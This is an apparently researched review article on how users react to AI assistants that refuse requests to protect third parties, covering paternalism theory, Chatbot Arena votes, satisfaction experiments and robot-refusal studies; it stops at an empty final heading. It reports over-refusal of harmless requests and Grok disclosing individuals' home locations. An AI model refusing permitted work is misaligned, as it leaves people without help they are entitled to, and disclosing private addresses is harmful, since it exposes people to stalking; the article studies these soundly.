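# How users react when an AI assistant refuses a request to protect other people

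## Refusals that protect other people and how reactions to them are measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer most requests, but they sometimes decline one because the answer could hurt someone outside the conversation. A request for a private individual's home address is a clear case. For *Dear Chatbots, Don't Fuel Data Broker-Driven Doxxing*, an article from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, the writer asked four chatbots, "can you provide me with someone's home address?" None gave one straight away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that this would mean "sharing private personal information without their consent". Meta AI said it couldn't help and offered to talk about something else.

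In December 2025, the technology news site Futurism gave people's names to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and for nearly every name Grok returned a place where the person might live. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable prompts, citing privacy. *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, classifies the disclosures as harm that has already occurred rather than as a risk.

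A third-party refusal is a refusal made to avoid possible harm to someone other than the user. The user leaves without an answer, and the benefit goes to a stranger who will probably never hear of it. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that an assistant has to respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society. That may be right as ethics, but it leaves open how users feel when an assistant puts someone else's claim ahead of theirs.

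### Kinds of refusal

Assistants also decline for reasons that have nothing to do with other people. In a user-protective refusal, the assistant declines because answering could harm the user, as when someone asks for a plan to fast for a month. In a capability refusal, the assistant lacks the knowledge, data or tools to answer, such as access to yesterday's news or the ability to draw. Other refusals are based on law or company policy. For example, a shop may instruct its chatbot to decline every question that isn't about the shop.

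In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) drew the broadest distinction, between what an assistant cannot do and what it should not do. They collected more than 8,600 refusals from public datasets that developers use to train assistants, and defined 16 categories. The "cannot" categories cover missing skills and missing information, while the "should not" categories include law, privacy, explicit content and the instructions of whoever built the product. Their privacy category covers requests to reveal personal details even where revealing them is legal, since the answer could still enable stalking or harassment. An assistant may therefore refuse to give out an address even when no law forbids it, although many laws do protect other people and the two reasons for refusing often coincide. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version of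 the company's rules for its models, put obeying the law, respecting creators and protecting privacy in one short list.

The team gave up on making its categories exclusive, because anyone can construct a request that belongs to several. A user who asks a text-only model for a graphic image runs into a content rule and a missing ability at once. For reactions to third-party refusals, the troublesome overlap is between harm to the user and harm to others:

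- Someone who wants to know how fast a car can take a blind bend endangers themselves and whoever is coming the other way.
- A recipe for a home-made stimulant puts the cook at risk, and also the neighbours and the friends who try it.
- A user who asks for an article claiming that a diet cures cancer may believe it and stop treatment, or may post it and lead a reader to stop theirs.

Readers can learn very little about refusals that protect other people from an experiment on "refusals about drugs" unless the researchers also report whom the refusals were meant to protect.

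Studies often cannot separate refusals that protect other people from those that protect the user, because the usual coding schemes do not record whom a refusal is meant to protect. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and sorted the refusals by their stated reason. Of these refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's own rules or policies, and 1% cited a lack of ability. The ethical category combines harm, impropriety and illegality, and the requests ranged from violent crime to suicide and self-harm, so the 70% figure does not show how many refusals were for the user's sake and how many were for someone else's.

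The same figures show that the reason for a refusal and the reason a user sees can differ. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its own. A direct refusal declines without a reason or an alternative, and Meta AI's reply about the address comes close to one. The request had named no one, so asking whose address was meant would also have been a good reply. After a direct refusal, the user has to guess whether the obstacle was the stranger's privacy, a company rule or a missing database, and then reacts to the guessed reason.

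An assistant can also refuse a request that is in fact harmless, which is called over-refusal. *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the example "How to break into the car detailing business?", which a model might mistake for a question about breaking into cars. This case is easy to judge because anyone who reads the question carefully can see that it is harmless.

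*ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* describes a harder case. Novak asked several chatbots for his own contact details. ChatGPT supplied a phone number. Claude declined on the ground of individuals' privacy, and so did Grok, although Grok had recognised that the number was his own. The refusals withheld the details from the person they were meant to protect. His request was harmless, so by the definition these were over-refusals. Yet an assistant usually cannot check who is typing, and the same request from an angry stranger would have been dangerous. This makes it a dual-use request, one whose answer serves both harmless and harmful purposes. Any count of over-refusals therefore depends on who the person counting assumes is asking.

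### What paternalism means, and what users may mean by it

A user whose request is refused may well call the assistant paternalistic. The word has a fairly exact meaning in philosophy, and its background is the harm principle, which John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may force an adult to do something, or to refrain from it, only when his conduct threatens someone else. Making him healthier, happier or more virtuous is not reason enough. Mill had no objection to people reasoning or pleading with a man for his own good, only to their forcing him.

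Paternalism is limiting what a person can do for that person's own good, which is just what Mill ruled out. Gerald Dworkin, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, sets three conditions. Somebody acts paternalistically towards another person if:

1. the act interferes with that person's liberty or autonomy;
2. the person has not consented to it;
3. the actor does it only because they believe it will improve that person's welfare, or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

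Withholding information can satisfy the first condition if the person has a right to it, as a patient has a right to a diagnosis. Probably no one has a right to an answer from a chatbot, so some refusals meant to protect the user may not be paternalism in Dworkin's sense, though they surely resemble it closely.

A third-party refusal does not meet the third condition, whether or not it meets the first. Claude's stated reason for withholding the address was the resident's consent, not the user's welfare. Preventing harm to others is also the only reason for interference that Mill accepted. Such a refusal can still be wrong, because the harm principle only determines what kind of reason may count, and an assistant can have the right kind of reason but badly misjudge the risk.

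Dworkin wonders whether "only" is too strong, since people often interfere for mixed reasons, as in the blind bend case. One sensible test is whether the danger to others would have been enough by itself. Consent also matters. Dworkin calls a ban on making cigarettes "impure" paternalism because it restricts the manufacturer for the sake of smokers who have accepted the risk. A ban on polluting the air is different because the people breathing it haven't agreed to the risk. By the same reasoning, an assistant that won't help a user make drugs for willing adult friends is being paternalistic towards the friends, but one that protects a stranger's address is not being paternalistic towards anybody.

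Users may call such a refusal paternalistic because they feel overruled. *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?* (Fox, 2019) describes Seana Shiffrin's view that it is paternalist to substitute your own judgement for another person's, on a matter within that person's control, because you think your judgement is better, even if you aren't acting for that person's good. On her account, social workers who take children into care treat the parents paternalistically, even though they act for the children. A landlord who has decided she has good reason to trace a former tenant could make the same complaint about a chatbot that overrules her and refuses to help. Fox thinks Shiffrin's definition is too broad, and by Dworkin's conditions he is right, but the landlord's grievance doesn't depend on whether the refusal counts as paternalism.

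The user may also feel judged. Cornell argues in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* that paternalism is wrong because it implies that the actor knows better and the other person cannot be relied on to judge well. Moralising, or telling the user that they or their request is morally wrong, sends a harsher message.

Shiffrin and Cornell discuss doubts about a person's competence, whereas suspicion is doubt about a person's intentions. Refusing to give a user someone's address implies that the user might be a stalker. Fox argues that the insult in paternalism is an ordinary lack of respect, found in many other dealings between people, and that the paternalist's care for the person softens it. An assistant that refuses in order to protect a stranger can't soften the insult this way, because it isn't refusing out of care for the user. If Fox is right, users might find suspicion more insulting than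 paternalism, but this is a guess that an experiment could test.

Li and colleagues borrow a similar division from linguistic research on politeness, in which a refusal threatens both a person's wish to be well thought of and their wish to act without interference. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a proposal for refusals informed by psychology, adds the user's sense of being understood. Asking users only whether the assistant was "paternalistic" will combine all of these complaints into one score.

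### How researchers measure reactions

Rating scales give researchers the most control. Participants see a refusal and score it on measures such as trust or annoyance. Wester and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Li and colleagues, compared styles of denial by how frustrating, useful, appropriate and relevant users found them. Researchers can hold the request fixed and change one thing, such as whether the stated reason is danger to the user or to a neighbour. If they assign participants at random, a difference in scores comes from that change. But participants often judge a request that somebody else wrote, and a person who never wanted the information loses nothing when the assistant withholds it. Scores also record what people report at the time, which may be a poor guide to what they do the following week.

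In a vote, a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Votes can be collected in very large numbers and make it easy to calculate a refusal penalty, the drop in ratings or votes that a refusal gets compared with an ordinary answer. The penalty is harder to interpret, because a vote against a refusal may mean that the voter was irritated by it or just liked the other answer more, and voters seldom have to say which. The person the refusal protects, such as someone whose address was requested, doesn't vote.

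Interviews are better at this because an interviewer can ask whether the user felt suspected, judged or overruled, and can follow a reaction over time. Following reactions over time matters in fields like mental health support, where Tang and colleagues (2026), again in Li and colleagues' summary, found that a refusal can unfold as part of a relationship rather than as a single event. Refusals in that setting often protect the user, so the finding may not apply to refusals that protect other people. Interview samples are usually small and cannot show how common a reaction is. People may also be reluctant to tell a researcher about some requests, such as one for a former partner's address.

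Complaints on forums and in app reviews come from people who wanted what the assistant refused to provide, unlike the participants in most experiments. They are useful for discovering what goes wrong and how users describe it, but nearly useless for estimating how common these reactions are, because users who aren't bothered by a refusal don't write about it. Those who do write give their own account of how innocent the request was.

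Conversation logs show whether a user rephrased the refused request, argued, changed the subject or stopped, but not why. A user who rephrases may be clearing up a misunderstanding or trying to get around the safeguard, and the two can look identical in the logs. The reason is even harder to infer when a user stops, because one company's logs don't show whether the user accepted the refusal or switched to a competitor's product.

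Benchmarks count a model's refusals on a fixed set of requests and do not observe users. Ai2's compliance rate, for example, is the percentage of requests that the model directly carries out. A low rate is good on requests the model should decline, but it means over-refusal on harmless look-alikes such as the car-detailing question. Li and colleagues similarly gave models 200 requests and used another AI model to sort the replies. In a check of 100 replies, it agreed with the human judgment about compliance 95 times. They state that they studied what models write and did not test its effect on trust or shame. They also built their set around ten requests from each of 14 categories of harm, so their percentages apply to that set and not to ordinary use. Gabriel and colleagues say that evaluation generally concentrates on the model and neglects its interactions with people.

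Three views of how users react to refusals lead to different predictions about the replies to the address request. The first is that users dislike any refusal, so they should dislike Claude's remark about consent and Meta AI's bare reply about equally. The second is that users accept refusals they think are justified, so most should forgive both replies about the address but resent a refusal to discuss car detailing. The third is that users react to the wording, so they should prefer Claude's reply to Meta AI's because it gave a reason.

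## The view that users dislike refusals whatever the reason

On the view that users dislike refusals whatever the reason, users judge an assistant by whether it helps, and a refusal is a failure to help. The reason for the refusal makes little difference to them. A chatbot might decline to provide a landlord's home address to protect the landlord's privacy, a plan for a month-long fast because the user could starve, or today's gold price because it has no live prices. In each case, the user can't do what they wanted to do with the answer.

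Older research on people and machines, some of it collected in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025), makes this view plausible. Users of earlier digital assistants often became frustrated or lost interest when the assistant couldn't respond properly. People also tend to treat a machine that talks as a partner in conversation, and expect it to cooperate and keep the conversation going. A refusal disappoints these expectations equally, whether it protects a stranger, protects the user or admits ignorance.

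On this view, users dislike a refusal even when there is a good reason for it, though they may well dislike a rude refusal more than a polite one. If the view is right, most people shown a refusal and an ordinary answer should choose the answer.

### Votes between refusals and answers

Chatbot Arena, a free public website for comparing language models, allows something close to that test. A visitor types a request and gets two answers side by side, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can vote for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and the site shows the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which uses these votes to study rising standards among users, points out that voters therefore can't judge a model by its reputation.

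Pasch started with 57,477 of these comparisons and kept the 49,938 in which the visitor had made a single request. He left out longer conversations because a follow-up message might clarify the request or try to get around a model's safeguards. That left almost 100,000 answers to sort, so he labelled 3,500 by hand and used them to train a small language model to sort the rest.

The classifier put each answer into one of five groups. In an ethical refusal, the assistant declines because the request is illegal, immoral, inappropriate or unsafe; in a technical refusal, it declines because it isn't able to do the task. Ethical and technical disclaimers are answers that mention an ethical concern or a technical limit but attempt the task anyway. Everything else is an ordinary answer.

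Two of the labelling rules affect what the results mean. If a model gave both an ethical and a technical reason, Pasch counted the refusal as ethical. He also counted an answer as a refusal if it declined the request but offered something else, such as legal alternatives to an illegal drug. One of his examples of an ethical refusal is a bare "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request" in reply to a question about hacking a computer. That reply gives no reason, so the label must be based partly on the request.

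The classifier matched Pasch's own labels on 88% of the answers he had held back from training. Errors on that scale are more likely to hide a refusal penalty than to create one, because ordinary answers misclassified as refusals make refusals look more popular than they are.

The penalty was still large. Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons and technical refusals won 16%. Ethical refusals won 8%, tied 41%, and lost 51%.

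Ties were more common for refusals than for ordinary answers, which tied 31% of the time, so leaving ties out gives a fairer comparison. Of every 100 comparisons that involved an ethical refusal, 59 had a winner, and the refusal won 8 of those, or about 14%. Ordinary answers won 36 out of 69, or about 52%, and technical refusals won 16 out of 62, or about 26%. Without ties, ethical refusals still won only about a quarter as often as ordinary answers, compared with a little over a fifth when ties are counted.

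Even these figures overstate how well refusals do, because they include comparisons in which both models refused, and a refusal wins much more often against another refusal. When the other model gave an ordinary answer, ethical refusals won only 4% of comparisons and technical refusals 13%. Ethical disclaimers won 27%, so voters seem to have tolerated a warning as long as an answer came with it.

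Refusals are usually short and Arena voters like long answers, but brevity clearly doesn't explain the whole penalty for refusing. Pasch used a regression, a statistical method for estimating the effect of one thing while holding others constant, to control for length, the models involved and the type of opposing answer. An ethical refusal still reduced the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21. The 37-point figure can't be literally right, because an ordinary answer has only a 36% chance of winning. Simple regressions like this one can overestimate effects when the true rates are close to zero.

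### Why ethical refusals do worse than technical ones

The gap between ethical and technical refusals seems to count against the view that the reason hardly matters. Pasch considered arguments that users might resent an ethical refusal as moralising, or might respect it as a sign of integrity and see a technical refusal as incompetence. Ethical refusals did worse in the votes, contrary to the second argument.

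However, ethical and technical refusals respond to different requests, so they compete with different answers. If a user asks for the current gold price and one model replies that it has no live data, the other model probably has none either, and can only say the same, quote an old price or make one up. If the user asks how to hack a computer, a model that doesn't refuse may supply exactly what the user wanted. An ethical refusal is therefore more likely to compete with a useful answer. Pasch's regression controls for whether the rival answer was a refusal and how long it was, but not for how useful it was. The gap between the two kinds of refusal may reflect that difference in usefulness and have little to do with the reasons given for refusing.

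Ethical reasons may also offend users. Li and colleagues observe that such reasons shift the blame for a refusal onto the user, whereas "I don't have live data" leaves it with the machine. The votes can't show which explanation is right. But technical refusals, which put no blame on the user, also lost heavily, so a good part of the penalty must come from the missing answer.

### Who was voting, and on what

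The models in this dataset all predate 2025, and the voters were an unusual group. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the platform's paper, says most of them were probably hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. It also says the platform measured helpfulness and overlooked safety.

The direction of this bias is unclear. A hobbyist who asks for a bomb recipe only to see which model complies might vote for that model because its answer is more interesting, or for the model that refused because it passed the test. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) also notes that open voting sites give visitors no particular incentive to vote well, and that nobody knows how many vote more or less at random. Random votes can't explain the penalty, because they pull all win rates closer together. With more careful voters, the penalty would probably have been larger.

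A more serious difference from everyday use is that an Arena voter often sees another model's answer to the same request next to the refusal. Someone who uses a single assistant sees only the refusal, and may never learn that another model would have helped. The votes therefore don't show how much the refusal alone would have annoyed people.

The main problem with using Pasch's data to study reactions to refusals that protect third parties is that the ethical label doesn't record whom a refusal protects. The categories of Li and colleagues have the same problem. Pasch's examples include illegal activities, advice on self-harm and a betting formula for recovering losses. The 8% is therefore an average over refusals that protect third parties and refusals that protect the user, in unknown proportions, and the data don't show which kind did better.

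### Human voters and AI judges

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers because this is much cheaper than asking people. If an AI judge rated refusals as poorly as users do, it could replace users in studies of this kind. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, tested this by giving the same Arena comparisons to two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B. Each model received the request and the two anonymous answers, then chose a winner or declared a tie.

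Ethical refusals won 31% of comparisons with GPT-4o as judge and 27% with Llama, against 8% with people. That overstates the disagreement, because the AI judges rarely declared ties, and fewer ties mean more wins for every kind of answer. With ties left out, the win rates are as follows:

| Type of answer | Human voters | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
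| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |

People and AI judges nearly agreed about technical refusals but disagreed sharply about ethical ones, and they ranked the two kinds in opposite orders. Pasch calls this a "moderation bias" in the AI judges. He attributes it to developers training these models to value safe behaviour, which leads the models to rate it highly in the responses they judge. He had no access to the training and doesn't claim to have shown the cause. The AI judges may instead have been better at noticing when a refusal was correct, because they had no use for the answer themselves. Pasch takes no position on whether the people or the models judged better.

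If ethical refusals lost only because they are short and contain nothing useful, an AI judge should mark them down about as heavily as technical refusals, which are also short and useless. People marked ethical refusals down further, and that extra dislike must come from something that matters to the person asking, such as losing a good answer or feeling accused. A company relying on AI judges of this kind would therefore badly underestimate how unpopular its ethical refusals are, although both judges are old models and newer ones may behave differently. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compares users' views of refusals with evaluations by GPT-4o and by reward models, which score answers during training.

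No one has yet estimated the penalty from newer votes. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed 128,317 Arena comparisons from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. They measured thirteen features of each answer, including its length, its tone and its use of tables, but not whether it was a refusal. Their data separate "both are bad" votes (15% of the total) from ties (17%). Together these make up 32%, almost the same as the share of ties in Pasch's data, so his ties probably include many votes that rejected both answers. Some of the 41% of ethical refusals that tied may therefore have been just as unwelcome as those that lost.

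Fradkin and colleagues also found that voters valued accuracy above every other quality the study measured. This suggests that users may not dislike every refusal. When an assistant doesn't know the answer, people who care about accuracy might prefer a refusal to a false answer.

### Refusals compared with false answers

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this view with 599 American adults in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. Each participant read 18 everyday questions, such as whether to wash chicken before cooking it or what happens if you swallow gum, and the replies of what looked like a live AI system. The researchers had prepared three replies to each question in advance: a true answer, a false answer made by changing important facts in the true one, and a refusal that read "I'm unable to answer that question" or something very similar.

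They divided the participants into five groups:

- One group saw no refusals, only nine true answers and nine false ones.
- Two groups saw two refusals, with eight true and eight false answers. For one of these groups the refusals came with a short explanation.
- Two groups saw four refusals, with seven true and seven false answers. Again, one of the groups got explanations.

The explanation was either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. These were all capability refusals, and none mentioned harm to anyone. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5, and rated the accuracy of the true and false answers on a similar scale.

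Participants gave true answers about 3.8 for satisfaction, false answers about 3.0, and refusals without an explanation 1.2, close to the lowest possible score. They could partly tell the true answers from the false ones, rating their accuracy at about 3.9 and 3.1, but they were still more satisfied with false answers than with unexplained refusals.

This is good evidence for the view, though it's easy to overstate. A score of 3.1 is the middle of the scale, so participants had doubts about the false answers but did not generally recognise them as false. An answer that may well be true has some value, and participants who believed a false one in this experiment suffered no consequences. People might choose differently if they were about to act on the answer. The wording of the question also biases the result slightly. Participants rated their satisfaction "with the AI's answer", and a refusal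 doesn't contain one, so someone could give it the lowest score and still think the system was right to refuse.

Explanations helped only when refusals were rare. For participants who saw two refusals, an explanation raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. For those who saw four, it raised satisfaction from 1.24 to 1.41, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues checked whether explanations worked by making the system seem more confident, and found no reliable evidence that they did. Repetition may be part of the reason explanations helped less after four refusals. There were only two explanations, so these participants read each one twice rather than once, and an explanation may be less convincing the second time, though the study wasn't designed to test that.

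Even at its best, an explained refusal scored more than a point below a false answer. Across all 18 replies, satisfaction averaged 3.21 among participants who saw two explained refusals and 3.38 among those who saw none, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The "rare" rate of two refusals in 18 (11%) was also fairly high, since refusals of both kinds made up about 6% of the answers in Pasch's Arena data.

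### Disliking a refusal without disliking the assistant

After the last question, participants rated the system as a whole on 13 items, covering whether it was likable, competent, trustworthy and useful, and whether they intended to use it in future. The effect of refusals almost disappeared in these ratings, and Nahar and colleagues found no significant difference between the five groups. The system that never refused scored 0.09 points higher than the average of the systems that did, with a margin of error from 0.10 points lower to 0.28 points higher. Refusals are therefore unlikely to have a large effect on the overall rating, at least after 18 questions and about 15 minutes.

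The participants gave individual refusals almost the worst score available, but then rated the system about as highly as people who had never seen it refuse did. This makes it hard to conclude that refusals make users dislike the assistant just because users dislike the refusals.

The average conceals a difference between people with a high and a low need for cognitive closure, meaning how much they want definite answers and dislike uncertainty. Participants answered questions about this need before the experiment. Those with a high need rated the system that never refused 0.41 points above the ones that did. Those with a low need showed the opposite preference, though that difference could have been due to chance. Oddly, people with a high need rated the individual refusals no more harshly than others did, despite preferring the system that never refused. They were also worse at telling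 true answers from false ones, so an assistant that always answers was more likely to mislead them than others.

Participants rated the refusing systems' remaining answers as no more accurate than those of the system that never refused. They were right, because the refusals had replaced true and false answers in equal numbers, and exactly half of the remaining answers were false in every group. An assistant that refuses when it doesn't know should be more reliable when it does answer, but it is still unknown whether users would notice and reward an assistant that refuses only when it would otherwise be wrong.

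### A baseline for third-party refusals

Nahar and colleagues provide a baseline for third-party refusals. The refusals in their study accused nobody, protected no stranger and withheld nothing that the system claimed to know, so users were left only with the disappointment of asking a question and getting no answer. That alone lowered satisfaction to 1.2 on a five-point scale. Any refusal that protects another person will also cause this disappointment.

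Users' reactions to a refusal that protects someone else will also include things that the experiment left out. A tenant who asks for her landlord's address and is refused may feel suspected, which would make her reaction worse, or she may see the landlord's point, which would make it better. Neither is possible when a system responds that it couldn't find enough information about chewing gum. We can't predict from the baseline which effect is stronger, and at 1.2 it leaves hardly any room on the scale for a worse reaction. An experiment on third-party refusals would have to ask about more than satisfaction with the answer.

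The votes in Pasch's study are more relevant, since some of the ethical refusals did protect other people. But the data don't separate those refusals from the rest, and votes, like satisfaction scores, don't show whether users think the assistant was right to refuse. A voter can prefer an answer that explains how to get into someone else's computer and still believe that no assistant should give it.

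People who think users accept justified refusals can object that these averages mix justified refusals with mistaken ones. In Pasch's data, about 70% of the ethical refusals were replies to requests that an automatic safety filter had not flagged, including requests for light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. A user who can't get help with a joke has good reason to be annoyed, and we can't tell from their vote how they would react to a refusal to help a stalker. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, every refusal that participants saw was unnecessary, because all the questions were harmless and had known answers.

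Mixing justified and mistaken refusals probably doesn't explain the whole penalty. Suppose that only the refusals of flagged requests, the other 30%, were justified, and that the rest won none of their comparisons. The justified refusals would then have won about 27% of theirs, more than three times the overall 8% but below the 36% for ordinary answers. Users could still mind a justified refusal far less than a mistaken one, which would be compatible with the overall figure.

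## The view that users accept refusals they think justified

People often accept other people's refusals when they can see the reason for them. A locksmith who won't open a flat without proof of residence inconveniences a tenant who has lost her keys and papers, but she probably still wants him to have that rule because it keeps strangers out of her flat. According to the view that users accept refusals they think justified, they judge an AI assistant in the same way, accepting a refusal to give out a stranger's address, even if it disappoints them, but resenting a refusal to discuss car detailing.

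Supporters of this view can accept most of the evidence from votes and satisfaction scores, because they need to claim only that users mind a justified refusal less than a pointless one and think the assistant was right. Pasch made a similar prediction based on earlier research on trust in AI, which suggests that people tolerate limits more readily when they see them as legitimate, proportionate and well meant. He expected refusals about jokes, fiction or political satire to do worse in the Arena votes than refusals about illegal activities or hate speech.

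### Votes on requests that a safety filter flagged

To test this, Pasch took every request that had drawn an ethical refusal and ran it through OpenAI's moderation tool, an automatic filter that flags text involving violence, self-harm, hate, sexual content or illegal activity. He then compared how the refusals had done in the votes:

| Request | Number of refusals | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
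| Flagged | 796 | 11% | 43% | 45% |
| Not flagged | 1,859 | 7% | 55% | 38% |

Refusals won more often when the request was flagged, as Pasch predicted, and with this many votes the difference is too large to be chance. But it is small compared with the refusal penalty. With ties left out, refusals won about 20% of comparisons on flagged requests and 11% on the others, while ordinary answers won 52% across the whole dataset. The gap between refusals and ordinary answers was therefore only about a fifth smaller for flagged requests. With ties counted, refusals won 11% of comparisons on flagged requests, well below the 27% that the overall win rate had left possible.

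Even this modest gain may have little to do with users accepting the refusal. If a request is obviously harmful, the other model is more likely to refuse too, and refusals do much better against other refusals than against ordinary answers. Suppose refusals always won 4% of comparisons with ordinary answers, as they did in the data as a whole, and 16% of comparisons with anything else. They would win 7% overall if a quarter of the comparisons were with something other than an ordinary answer, and 11% if that share rose to 58%. The whole difference could arise this way without any voter rating a refusal more highly because it was justified. The larger share of ties on flagged requests fits this explanation, since a voter shown two refusals has little reason to prefer either. Pasch compared raw percentages here, without the controls he used when estimating the overall penalty.

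The filter could also have hidden some acceptance of refusals. None of the categories Pasch lists concerns privacy, so a request for a stranger's address may well have counted as unflagged. If voters thought refusing such requests was justified, their votes would have raised the win rate of refusals in the unflagged group, which was supposed to contain the unjustified ones.

Pasch also reports results for six categories of flagged request. Refusals won 17% of comparisons on requests flagged for hate, 15% on illegal activity and 11% on harassment. The filter also checks for self-harm, but Pasch gives no separate result for it, so the figures don't show whether voters judge refusals that protect other people differently from refusals that protect the user.

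Some of the category figures are also doubtful. Illegal activity and violent illegal activity have exactly the same percentages of wins, losses and ties. Sexual content and violence also match each other exactly, with 5% wins each. One matching pair could be a coincidence, but two suggest a copying mistake, and it's impossible to tell from the figures which rows are right. Hate and harassment have no duplicates, and in these categories the likely victim is most clearly someone other than the user. But they contain only 41 and 98 refusals, with about 7 and 11 wins respectively.

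If the figure for illegal activity is right, refusals in that category account for nearly all of the advantage that refusals of flagged requests had. These 443 refusals would have won about 66 comparisons, out of the roughly 88 won by all 796 refusals of flagged requests. The other 353 would have won about 6%, no better than refusals of requests that the filter passed. Voters may have been readier to accept a refusal to help with a crime, but some crimes, such as breaking into a computer, hurt someone else, while others, such as taking an illegal drug, mainly hurt the person who commits them. Voters may also have been responding to the law itself, which gives a clearer boundary than an assistant's estimate of harm.

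### Robots that refuse to do wrong

Experiments on how people interact with robots make it much clearer whom a refusal protects. Researchers in this field became interested in refusals before chatbots were common, because a robot that obeys every spoken command can easily be told to do something wrong. Briggs, Williams and colleagues argue in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* that robots must be able to reject commands that could harm people, and they treat when to refuse and how to refuse as separate problems.

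In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) showed 58 American adults videos of a robot teaching two students to play Battleship, a game in which players hide their fleets from each other. One student leaves to take a phone call. The other asks the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot refuses either gently, with a question such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or with a rebuke such as "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Every participant saw all four combinations of request and refusal, in varying orders.

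These refusals protect a third party, the absent student, who would otherwise lose the game or her privacy. Participants rated the request about the wallet as much more serious than the request for a hint. They also rated the robot's harshness on a scale where 50 meant just right, and these ratings depended on both the request and the reply. They found the rebuke clearly too harsh for the hint request. For the wallet request, the rebuke seemed about right, and there was weak evidence that participants found the gentle question too soft.

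The rebuke also made the robot less likable when the student had asked for a hint, but no other combination produced a clear drop in likability. This is some of the best evidence for the view that justification matters, because the robot could bluntly tell a person they were wrong and lose little goodwill if the request was bad enough.

The evidence is weaker than that comparison suggests. Jackson and colleagues measured its strength with Bayes factors, which show how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. A factor of 1 favours neither. The factor was 9.5 for an effect of the robot's phrasing on its likability and 1.1 for an effect of the seriousness of the request, so it is unclear whether seriousness affected likability at all.

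Two later experiments used a wider range of requests. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, ran the first in person with 31 students at an engineering university. Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don't Ask Such Things*, repeated it online in 2025 with 200 people, nearly all of them North American. In the story, Sam and Riley are building a circuit with a robot that keeps score and gives out the codes they need to collect their pay. When Sam goes to the toilet, Riley asks the robot to tamper with the pay codes, help cheat on the task, join in bullying or play a harmless prank.

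The robot always objected, in one of four styles. It could be blunt, or formal and apologetic with an appeal to the rules, or chummy, or so indirect that it only hinted at disapproval. Each online participant watched four short videos that covered every request and every style once. Their average ratings for each request, on scales from 1 to 7, were as follows:

| Riley's request | How wrong it was | How appropriate the robot's reply was | How firm the reply was (4 = matched the request) |
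|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with pay codes | 6.52 | 5.71 | 2.83 |
| Cheating on the task | 5.18 | 5.55 | 3.61 |
| Bullying | 5.16 | 5.69 | 3.08 |
| Playful prank | 3.57 | 5.34 | 3.88 |

Participants rated tampering with the pay codes almost three points worse than the prank. But they rated the robot's objection to the tampering only about a third of a point more appropriate than its objection to the prank, and even that difference may be due to chance. If people accept refusals in proportion to the harm they prevent, the objection to the prank should have scored much lower.

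The seriousness of the request did affect the ratings in the last column. Participants thought the robot's reply to tampering was much too polite and its reply to the prank was about right. As in the Battleship experiment, they wanted firmer replies to worse requests. Even the blunt style was rated slightly polite, so the experiment didn't include a reply that most people would have found rude.

The style of the objection had a clearer effect on how appropriate it seemed. The formal, apologetic style scored 6.14 and the hints scored 5.14. Participants in the online study preferred formal or blunt objections whatever Riley asked for, but in the smaller original experiment preferences varied with the request.

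Participants could also say what else they would want to know before judging the robot in real life, and about 65 of the 200 mentioned its ethical reasoning or the history between the people involved. One wrote that a harsher reply would be justified if Riley had made inappropriate requests before. Around 20 worried about what data the robot collected or whom it might tell. Some people who approve of a robot's objection may therefore still dislike the idea of it monitoring them, which an appropriateness score would not measure.

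These experiments give the view its firmest support by showing that people who watch a machine object to a wrong request generally think it behaved well. Average scores were above 5 out of 7 even for the prank. Participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, but a person could be dissatisfied with a refusal and still consider it appropriate.

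But the participants in the robot experiments were spectators. They had no use for the money in the wallet, and they had just seen the person who would be wronged. Someone who asks a chatbot for a stranger's address may have a pressing reason to want it and may never have met the stranger. The experiments also didn't include a robot that refused a completely innocent request or one that did what it was told, which would have been useful comparisons.

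In one vignette from *When Robots Say No* (2025), a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot either lifts it despite the risk, refuses because the load "could harm me or others", or refuses and offers to fetch a dolly. Participants rate each response on trust, appropriateness and several other qualities. The researchers use a statistical model of those ratings as one way to decide when and in what style a robot should refuse. The "others" in the robot's explanation could include the supervisor, so this example mixes protecting other people with protecting the user.

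### Which requests people think an assistant should refuse

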